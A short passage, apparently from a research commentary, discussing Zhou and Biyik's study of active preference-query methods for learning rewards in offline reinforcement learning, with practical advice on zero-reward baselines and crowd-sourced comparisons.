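Better prediction did not lead to better policies. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies with IQL on the learned rewards, the active methods all performed similarly, either matching the true reward or doing slightly worse. All the reward models may have been accurate enough for these tasks. Or the reward may hardly have mattered, since the tasks include hopper, walker and HalfCheetah datasets, and wrong rewards also train good policies on some of these. Only runs with uninformative rewards on the same data and algorithm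 could distinguish these explanations.

Preference learning is also easier with simulated labels than with labels from people. When Zhou and Biyik used comparisons from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted preferences well. They attribute this to differences between the workers. A team with a real robot can start by checking a zero-reward run, which needs no labels. If people already find the resulting policy acceptable, a better rule for choosing queries is unlikely to help much. If they don't, the team has good reason to pay for comparisons, and its recordings should include varied behaviour for people to compare.
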